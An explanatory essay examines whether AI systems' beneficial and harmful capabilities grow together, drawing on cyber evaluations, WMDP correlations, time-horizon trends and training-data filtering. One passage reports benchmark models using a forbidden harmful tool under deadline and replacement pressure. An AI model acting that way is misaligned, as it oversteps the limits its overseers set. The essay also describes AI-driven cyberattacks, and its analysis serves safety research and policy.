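# Whether the beneficial and harmful capabilities of AI systems rise together, and what evidence would refute it

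## What it means for benefit and harm to rise together

Many skills of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dual-use, meaning people can use them for beneficial or harmful ends. For example, software maintainers need to find a program's flaws to repair them, and attackers need to find the same flaws to break in, so an AI system that gets better at finding flaws becomes more useful to both.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that does this work unusually well. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have used the flaw, which has since been patched, to crash machines remotely. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for such tasks, and Carlini and colleagues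 attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better both at patching flaws and at turning them into working attacks.

Whether AI systems follow that pattern in general is an open question, and a good deal of policy depends on the answer. If beneficial and harmful capabilities always grow together, a government that wants the medical and scientific gains must also prepare for stronger attackers, and slowing either kind of capability slows the other. If one can grow without the other, developers may be able to supply most of the good with little of the danger, and regulators can write narrower rules. But "rise together" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

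### Capability, propensity and outcome

Benefit capability is how well a system can do tasks whose results people would welcome, such as diagnosing disease or repairing software. Harm capability is how well it can do tasks that someone could use to advance serious harm, whether or not it agrees to do them. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who counts each refusal as a failure will underestimate a skilled model's harm capability.

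The choice of tasks can also mislead. Finding a flaw fits both definitions, so a tester who uses it to measure both beneficial and harmful capability will get two scores that agree by construction. An informative comparison needs different tasks, such as repairing a flaw and writing an attack that uses it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using five nonpublic software environments. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three.

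A model's capability for harm is also only part of what makes it dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a constraint that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well without providing centrifuges.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their model, more of a capability always raises the chance of success on a task that needs it, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a system can make bad bets because it is too averse to risk or not averse enough. They found that measuring both capability and propensity predicted behaviour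 better than measuring either alone, which suggests that propensity is not just another name for capability.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the tendency to do harm separately from the skill to do it. In each of its 5,874 scenarios, a model gets a task and two tools, and is told that either tool will complete the task. One tool is safe. The other is harmful, and the instructions forbid its use and spell out the consequences of using it. The safe tool fails every time, with a message attributing the failure to the software behind it. Meanwhile, the model receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages pressing it to finish, which mention deadlines, lost revenue, or the model's own replacement. The harmful tool is only a simulation and needs no input, so skill plays very little part in the choice. The score is the share of scenarios in which the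 model uses the harmful tool at any point.

Among the 12 models Sehwag and colleagues tested, that share ran from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 46.9%, against 18.6% without the pressure. When asked, the models almost always answered that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules does not explain this. Skill does not explain it either, because the share for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept the same model, tool and warnings.

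They then compared these results with each model's rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. General ability and safe behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. (The plot's caption gives this as the correlation with harmful choices instead, so even the sign is unclear.) The sample of 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, is too small to establish that the true correlation is zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. Still, two strong models from the same year landed at opposite ends of the range, which is enough to show that general ability is a poor guide to how safely a model behaves.

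A finding about a model's behaviour cannot replace a finding about its capability. If next year's models refuse dangerous requests more often, they may still be more capable of causing harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which testers assess what dangerous things a system can do and then assess its propensities to judge how likely harm is.

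Outcomes in the world depend on much more than the AI system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and withheld the model from general release. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared those firms with technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, mainly Chinese ones. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited did not change, and the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%. Although the model was much better at both attack and repair, the study found only the effects of better repair for these firms in the short run.

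Much of that is probably due to who held the model, and Mosk's data cover the vendors' fixes but not whether users installed them. Attackers also have their own tools. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported in November that state-linked and criminal groups were using frameworks of several AI agents to speed up break-ins.

### What the capabilities rise with

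Most evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks that let researchers compare systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, caution that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmarks are still the main way to see how two capabilities change, but researchers have to decide what to measure that change against, because "as AI scales up" can refer to at least three things.

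Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, gives the cleanest comparison because researchers can line up small and large models from one family and hold much else fixed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of compute follow an S-shaped curve that is flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. The paper also offers an explanation. Suppose a correct answer requires a model to get a long run of tokens (word fragments) right, and that its error on each token shrinks as a power of compute. Then the error on the whole answer, once it is small, also shrinks as a power of compute, and by one common estimate, halving it takes about 90 times the training compute. On that account, going from 90% to 95% multiplies the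 compute needed by about 90, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%.

General ability is a second axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one number for each model. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. The index is also harder to use for comparing benefit with harm if it already includes tests of harmful skills, or of skills very close to them, because harmful capability will then rise with the index partly because the index measures it.

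Governments have to plan by the third axis, calendar time, but it provides the weakest evidence of the three. AI systems have improved at most things over the past several years, so even two unrelated skills would both have improved.

### Four versions of the claim

With those distinctions in place, the claim that benefit and harm rise together splits into four.

- The association version holds that systems better at beneficial tasks are also better at harmful ones. It concerns the order of systems and is silent about the size of the gaps between them.
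- The equal-rate version holds that the two capabilities grow at the same pace, on a stated scale. Without the scale it has no definite meaning.
- The inseparability version holds that nobody can build a system with the benefit capability and without the harm capability.
- The real-world version holds that actual benefits and actual harms, and not only capabilities, grow in step.

If both capabilities grow at the same rate, systems will rank in the same order on both, so the equal-rate version implies the association version. But capabilities can be associated without growing at equal rates, as Anthropic's models illustrate. A month before Mythos Preview, the company described that model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts.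 When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Both skills improved from one model to the next, as the association version predicts, but the skill at attack rose sharply from near zero, which is hard to reconcile with one steady rate for both.

Inseparability is a claim about every system that anyone could build, including those nobody has tried to build yet. Association could hold across all existing models simply because developers train them in similar ways, but one deliberately different model would be enough to refute inseparability. A model that only refuses to write attacks would not refute it, because the model may still be able to write them. The inseparability claim also has to specify levels of capability. Opus 4.6 could repair much and exploit very little, so in a weak sense it already had one capability without the other. The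 harder question is whether anyone can build a model that repairs as well as Mythos Preview but still exploits very little.

The real-world version is less closely related to the other three. Harms could stay flat even if the other three are all true, provided defenders get the tools first, as they did in Mosk's study. Benefits and harms could also grow together for an unrelated reason, such as more people using AI, even if all three are false.

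### Comparing the two on a fair scale

Testing the equal-rate version requires comparing the sizes of improvements, and percentages are a poor unit for this. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the same real improvement changes a score a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends. Researchers often use log-odds instead. If p is the share of tasks a model gets right, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% gives 0, and 90% gives 2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they spread out scores near 0% and 100%.

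Suppose three models, A, B and C, score 50%, 70% and 90% on beneficial tasks and 10%, 20% and 40% on harmful ones.

| | A | B | C | Step A to B | Step B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial tasks (%) | 50 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful tasks (%) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Beneficial tasks (log-odds) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Harmful tasks (log-odds) | −2.20 | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

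The rankings agree perfectly, so the association version holds. In log-odds, benefit and harm rise by nearly the same amount in the first step (0.85 and 0.81) but not in the second (1.35 and 0.98), so the equal-rate version fails. In percentage points, benefit gains twice as much as harm in the first step and exactly as much in the second. As ratios, the harmful score quadrupled while the beneficial one less than doubled. All of these statements correctly describe the same six numbers, so the scale has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results.

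A score of exactly 0 or 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to adjust such scores slightly inward first, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does in its method for predicting missing benchmark scores. Benchmarks also differ in how sharply their scores respond to improvement. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the log-odds of a score equal a × (C − D), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. The same gain in C produces a larger change in log-odds on a benchmark with a steeper slope, so two equal gains could look unequal even in log-odds.

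In the example, a difference in slopes alone cannot reconcile the results with equal growth in the two capabilities. If the capabilities had grown equally and only the slopes differed, the harmful step would be the same fraction of the beneficial step each time, but the fraction is 0.96 the first time and 0.73 the second.

That conclusion treats the six scores as exact, but real scores have sampling error. If each test had 100 independent questions, the gap of 0.37 between the two second steps would have a standard error of about 0.51, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.16, and the gap starts to be distinguishable from chance. Rankings are much easier to establish than rates, so a researcher with a few models and short tests may be able to support the association version but have almost no evidence about the equal-rate one.

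The choice of scale for measuring benefit and harm also cannot be settled by statistics. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers who use the same AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and cares how often it is right, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and task length has no upper limit. As the agents improve, the first programmer sees smaller and smaller gains, while the second keeps seeing large ones. Attack and defence may differ in the same way. An intruder may need only one flaw that works, while a defender wants to find nearly all of them, so a single scale may not measure what matters to each.

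## The case that one general ability drives both

The most common reason for expecting beneficial and harmful capabilities to rise together is that both depend on skills that can serve any goal. A model that reasons well, writes working code and knows a lot of chemistry can help someone make a drug or a poison. On this view, when developers train a model to reason, program, plan and recall science, they improve both kinds of capability without training for each separately.

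The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, holds this view. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the capabilities that could automate valuable work "inherently dual-use", since "they may also lower barriers for malicious actors". One example is the design of plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. AI could cut parts of that work from weeks to days, and AISI attributes most of the time saved to skills such as finding information unaided, combining sources and running specialist software. Those skills are useful far beyond biology. Anthropic, a developer, makes the same argument when it attributes Mythos Preview's skill at attack to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

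Later results fit the argument too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. But a few very strong models that do well at everything are weak evidence of a general link. A more informative test is whether hazardous skill rises with general ability across many models, including mediocre ones.

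### Extracting one number from many tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made that check for hazardous knowledge in *Safetywashing*, although they mainly wanted to know which "safety" benchmarks merely track general capability, because a developer could use such a benchmark to present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

They studied 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had not had that tuning. For each group they collected scores on 12 benchmarks, covering school and competition mathematics, common sense, logic, medical examination questions and general academic knowledge. They then reduced those scores to a general capability factor, a single number for each model, using a method called principal component analysis:

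1. Arrange the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
3. Find the 12 weights, with squares summing to 1, that make the models' weighted totals differ from one another as much as possible. These weights are the first principal component.
4. Compute each model's weighted total. For model i this is Cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight on benchmark j.
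5. Rank the models by C and by their score on some other test, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Among the chat models whose C scores Ren and colleagues list, the lowest score is −7.56, for the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the highest is 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B. C does not depend on size alone. Llama-3 8B scores 1.10, higher than the older Falcon 40B, which has five times as many parameters and scores 0.54.

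The factor explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. If the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would explain about a twelfth, or 8%, plus a little by chance. The figure follows almost directly from how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of b tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 67.5% between capability tests. With r = 0.675 and b = 12, the formula gives 70%. So the general factor mostly reflects the tendency of models that do well on one test to do well on the others. It does not identify the cause, which could be a shared reasoning skill or larger training runs that improve many separate skills at once.

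### Hazardous knowledge as another capability test

The hazard tests came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The size of its correlation with the general factor was 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cyber.

*Safetywashing* reports all three correlations as negative because Ren and colleagues rescored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and they treated hazardous knowledge as unsafe. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly is therefore scored as less safe than one that answers 40%. The negative correlations mean that more capable models had more hazardous knowledge.

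For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The general factor provides a second comparison. It explains 70.8% of the variance in the twelve capability tests used to build it, so a typical one of those tests correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. The three WMDP hazard tests were not used to build the factor, but their correlations with it are within a few points of 84%, so statistically WMDP looks like another capability test.

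Two tests of social bias, however, correlated with the factor at only 28.5% and 33.2%. The method does not produce a strong correlation for every test, so the strong ones for WMDP are informative.

These correlations are estimates from 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry and 0.74 to 0.94 for biology. Several of the models come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some of the correlation also reflects shared subject matter and format, because MMLU, one of the 12 capability benchmarks, includes questions on virology, chemistry and computer security and, like WMDP, is multiple-choice. A factor built only from subjects such as mathematics and programming would be a cleaner comparison.

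### Newer models and the problem of release dates

Those models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the general factor has held up since then. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies of the same kind, in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. In one of those studies, a model's size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

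None of those results concerns hazardous knowledge, and there seems to be no repeat of the WMDP correlations across a similar number of models from 2025 or 2026. There are scattered scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives them for four open-weight models:

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 |
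| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 |

The bottom two models were built for programming. In chemistry, Qwen3-Coder trails Llama 4 Maverick by 10.6 points, more than sampling error would easily produce. Four models cannot establish a correlation, but the pattern suggests that training material matters as well as general ability. The scores also suggest a practical obstacle to repeating the study. Three of the four models are within about three points of one another in biology, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. When scores are this close, the models' order is partly random, and the measured correlation falls even if the underlying link is just as strong.

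Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied newer models but did not include hazard tests. It sorted 15 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 17) into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and computed rank correlations for every pair. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's result on a mathematics test therefore predicts its result in coding nearly as well as it predicts its result on another mathematics test. In a shorter account, Epoch AI writes that this points to "a common factor driving AI capabilities".

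Epoch also warns that release dates inflate such figures. Suppose three models from 2022 rank 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics, with 1 the weakest, and 3, 1 and 2 in hacking. The correlation between those rankings is −0.5. Three models from 2026 repeat the pattern but beat every 2022 model at both skills, so they rank 4, 5 and 6 in mathematics and 6, 4 and 5 in hacking. Across all six models the correlation is +0.66. Someone who pooled the two years would conclude that models that are better at mathematics are also better at hacking, although within each year they tended to be worse at it.

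Some of Epoch's benchmarks are vulnerable to this problem. One covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is less affected by chance than any single pair, but release dates can still affect it.

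This problem is smaller in Ren and colleagues' sample, because the chat models they list came out within about a year of one another. But the models range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, which creates a similar problem, since tiny models do badly at everything. The correlations therefore show that hazardous knowledge distinguishes weak models from strong ones. They are less informative about whether it distinguishes two strong models from the same year, which is the comparison a regulator is more likely to face.

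The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones provides a rough check that does not depend on correlations. If hacking skill had a separate driver, a developer six months behind in general ability could be two years behind in hacking, or ahead. AISI's trends report, using outside data from 2025, put the general lag at four to eight months. In cyber tests, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the strongest such model it had tested by mid-2026. Open-weight models were therefore about as far behind in hacking as in general ability, perhaps slightly further.

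### Growth rates on software and cyber tasks

Correlations between rankings bear only on the association version. For the equal-rate version, the time horizon offers a scale: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure begins with skilled people, whom METR, a nonprofit evaluator, pays to do the tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. With p for the chance of success, t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is

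ln(p/(1−p)) = β(ln h − ln t),

where β sets how fast success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%. The equation has the same form as the benchmark model of Ho and colleagues, with human time standing in for difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The difference doesn't show that software skill is growing faster, because AISI made its estimate in February 2026, before several much stronger models appeared, and used the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, while METR uses 50%.

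AISI also used METR's data to calculate a fairer comparison, for the same period and the same 80% level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how the software trend depends on the starting year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate cyber series from the firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method with help from ten security professionals.

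| Source | Tasks | Success level | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Largely software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR | Largely software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| AISI, from METR's data | Largely software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |
| AISI | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 |

The cyber and software doubling times in AISI's matched pair are close. A doubling time of 4.2 months means the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and one of 4.7 months means about sixfold. Leaving out any single model puts the cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure.

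The Lyptus figure fits less well. Comparing it with METR's estimate since 2024 suggests that software horizons double about twice as fast as cyber ones. The choice of tasks explains some of this gap. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its doubling time since 2024 fell by about a fifth, from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. That change is much smaller than the twofold gap. Errors in the human times probably don't explain the gap either, at least on METR's side. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and uncertain human times, and METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The evidence is therefore strong that software and cyber skills have both grown very fast, but mixed on whether they grow at the same rate.

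Even identical doubling times might not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon at 16 minutes, which would fall in the easier range if cyber tasks follow the same pattern, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

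The cyber series has become harder to continue since February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, but Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve cannot be used to estimate where it would start to fail. METR added harder tasks for its November estimate, so there is a current figure for software but no good cyber figure to compare it with.

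If better data showed that the two rates were equal, that would support the equal-rate version for software and hacking, on this scale. It would show little about biology, where the skills are further apart. It also would not establish a common cause, partly because METR's tasks include some on cybersecurity, so the two series overlap. Unequal rates would not refute the idea of one general ability, since scores on tests with different slopes can rise at different speeds as the same capability rises. The general-ability view implies that beneficial and harmful capabilities are associated, but it implies equal rates much less strongly.

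### From knowledge to skill, and from correlation to necessity

Critics of the WMDP correlations point out that choosing the right answer from four is very different from making a weapon, and developers accept this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate the ability to produce chemical weapons, and that WMDP leaves out information too sensitive to publish. Much of what such tests cover is ordinary science. Of the 3,773 knowledge questions in *FUSE* (2026), a newer set of tests for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, 3,469 (92%) concern general science that a person would need first. Topics closer to misuse appear mainly in its separate sets of defence scenarios and harmful requests. If hazard tests consist largely of basic biology and chemistry, it is unsurprising that scores on them rise with general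 ability.

Some testers now use more practical tests. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) supplements WMDP with two tests in which a model must find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. AISI's results suggest that practical skill follows knowledge after a delay. Models first outscored biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and first wrote workable protocols for laboratory experiments late that year. In 2025 they still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the DNA sequences in the wrong order. A high score on a knowledge test may therefore be an early sign of practical capability, but it is a poor measure of how much a model already has.

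The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model carry out an attack. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. That network had no active defences, so the result does not show what the model could do against a well-protected company.

But evidence from cybersecurity may make the ability look more general than it is. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had focused their training on those areas, where a computer can check answers automatically, and Epoch cautions that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. If one ability drove all progress, every area should have sped up. Hacking is also easy to check, because an attack either works or fails, so hacking and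 programming may have improved together partly because the same training method suits both. Laboratory biology, where checking an answer can take weeks of physical work, may not keep pace.

The correlations also cannot show that general ability and hazardous knowledge have to go together, because developers trained the models in broadly similar ways, on large collections of text that include textbooks, scientific papers and code. This limit matters most for the inseparability version. Squaring Ren and colleagues' correlations shows that 77% of the variation in hazard rankings goes with general ability for biology, 66% for chemistry and 74% for cyber. Some of the remainder is measurement error, and some may be real differences in what the models learned. Finding out how far a developer could widen those differences requires trying to build a capable model without the hazardous knowledge, for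 instance by filtering it out of the training data.

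## The case that a model can be built with one and not the other

Hazardous knowledge may rise with general ability only because of how developers train their models. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text that includes virology papers along with history books and recipes. A larger model trained on more text will learn more about all of these subjects. Its score on hazardous biology will then rise with its score on history, as in the correlations that Ren and colleagues measured, even if learning one subject doesn't help with the other. On this view, a developer can break the link by leaving hazardous material out of the training text.

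If that is right, a developer could build a model with the benefit capability but not the harm capability, which would refute the inseparability version. Developers can try to do this through data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the text before training, or through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses something it has learned.

### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering in unusual detail in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to train a model with no medical knowledge that was still good at everything else, including biology, the subject closest to medicine.

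Earlier filters mostly dropped whole documents. This removes harmless text and still lets medical facts through, because medical and non-medical text are often mixed in the same document. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's training collection had no medical tokens. In the documents that their document-level filter flagged, only half of the tokens were medical.

Filtering single tokens requires a label for every token, which is far too much work for people. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They found about 600 medical features in one of Google's models. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token that already counted. The second rule helps label all of "insert the catheter"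 as medical, not only the last word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which uses the words on both sides of a token and so can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. The classifier needed little enough computation to run on the whole collection.

They tried two versions of the filter. In one, the model still reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering.

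At the largest size, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical examination questions, one from India and one from the United States. On open-ended health questions, another AI model rated their answers about ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". But the filtered models showed no noticeable loss in mathematics, other sciences or the humanities. The main text reports no noticeable loss in biology either, though the figure caption mentions a slight one. A loss in biology would matter more than one in history, because useful knowledge is most at risk in subjects close to the hazardous one.

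### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Even the unfiltered versions of the smaller models were too weak for the medical examinations, so Rathi and Radford needed another measure to see how filtering changes with size. They used the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, and converted it into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = training compute of the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

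Suppose that training a filtered model takes 3,000 units of compute, and that an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well after 100 units. The slowdown is 30. If the unfiltered model needs only 0.43 units, the slowdown is about 7,000. These were roughly the results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models: about 30 for filtering documents and over 7,000 for replacing tokens. (The paper's appendix prints the ratio the other way up, which would make the second figure 1/7,000.)

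Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. Dividing the compute by 30 therefore divides the size by about 5.5, and dividing it by 7,000 divides the size by about 84. So the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained without filtering, and the one trained with filtered tokens did about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained without filtering.

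But the smallest unfiltered model in the comparison had 61 million parameters. (The paper also lists a 13-million-parameter model, but describes it only as part of a classifier.) Compute grows by a factor of about 890 from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model with about an eighth of the smallest model's compute. According to the appendix, straight lines connect the unfiltered models' results on a plot with logarithmic axes. The appendix does not mention extending the line beyond those results, but the 7,000 figure seems to require it. The figure of 30 lies well inside the tested range. For token filtering, the tested range supports a slowdown of at least about 890, and anything beyond that is extrapolation.

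A large slowdown can also correspond to a modest difference in loss. Loss usually falls as a power of compute, L = kC⁻ᵃ, where a is small. A slowdown of S then means that, at equal compute, the filtered model's loss is Sᵃ times the unfiltered model's. If a is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Document filtering's slowdown of 30 would then correspond to a loss 19% higher, and token filtering's slowdown of 7,000 to a loss 56% higher. Token filtering would have raised the loss about three times as much as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large.

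The slowdown grew with model size, which is the most important result for the future of filtering. The same equation can explain this if the filtered model's loss on medical text also falls as a power of compute, but with an exponent b smaller than the unfiltered model's a. Setting the two losses equal then gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1−b/a). If a is 0.05 and b is 0.03, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by about 2.5.

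*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests a reason. When a small model gets better at predicting medical papers, most of the gain comes from learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its gain comes from learning medicine, which a filtered model misses.

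The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a whole subject from the few passages that slip through. Some always will, because even their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but this makes the model worse at other subjects. Labelling may also become harder as models improve. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a company building the world's strongest model has no stronger one to label its data. That problem is probably manageable, because recognising that a passage is about medicine is much easier than practising medicine.

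### From medicine to hazardous biology

Medicine is a convenient stand-in for hazardous knowledge, but medical uses are also among the main benefits people hope for from AI. Rathi and Radford showed that a developer can separate one subject from the others, which is easier than separating a subject's harmful uses from its beneficial ones. Experiments on more hazardous material show how difficult it still is to separate those uses.

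O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove the kind of biology covered by WMDP, the set of hazard questions described earlier. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and dropped every document that contained at least two, about 8% of the total. A gentler version, used for the last part of training, restored flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

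The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge. These models look like a counterexample to the inseparability version, but two features of the experiment weaken that evidence.

One limitation is that even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology. After training, it answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. (They removed the questions that other models could guess before comparing filtered and unfiltered models.) The open-weight models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 78% and 86%. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could match those models at everything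 else and still have so little knowledge of hazardous biology.

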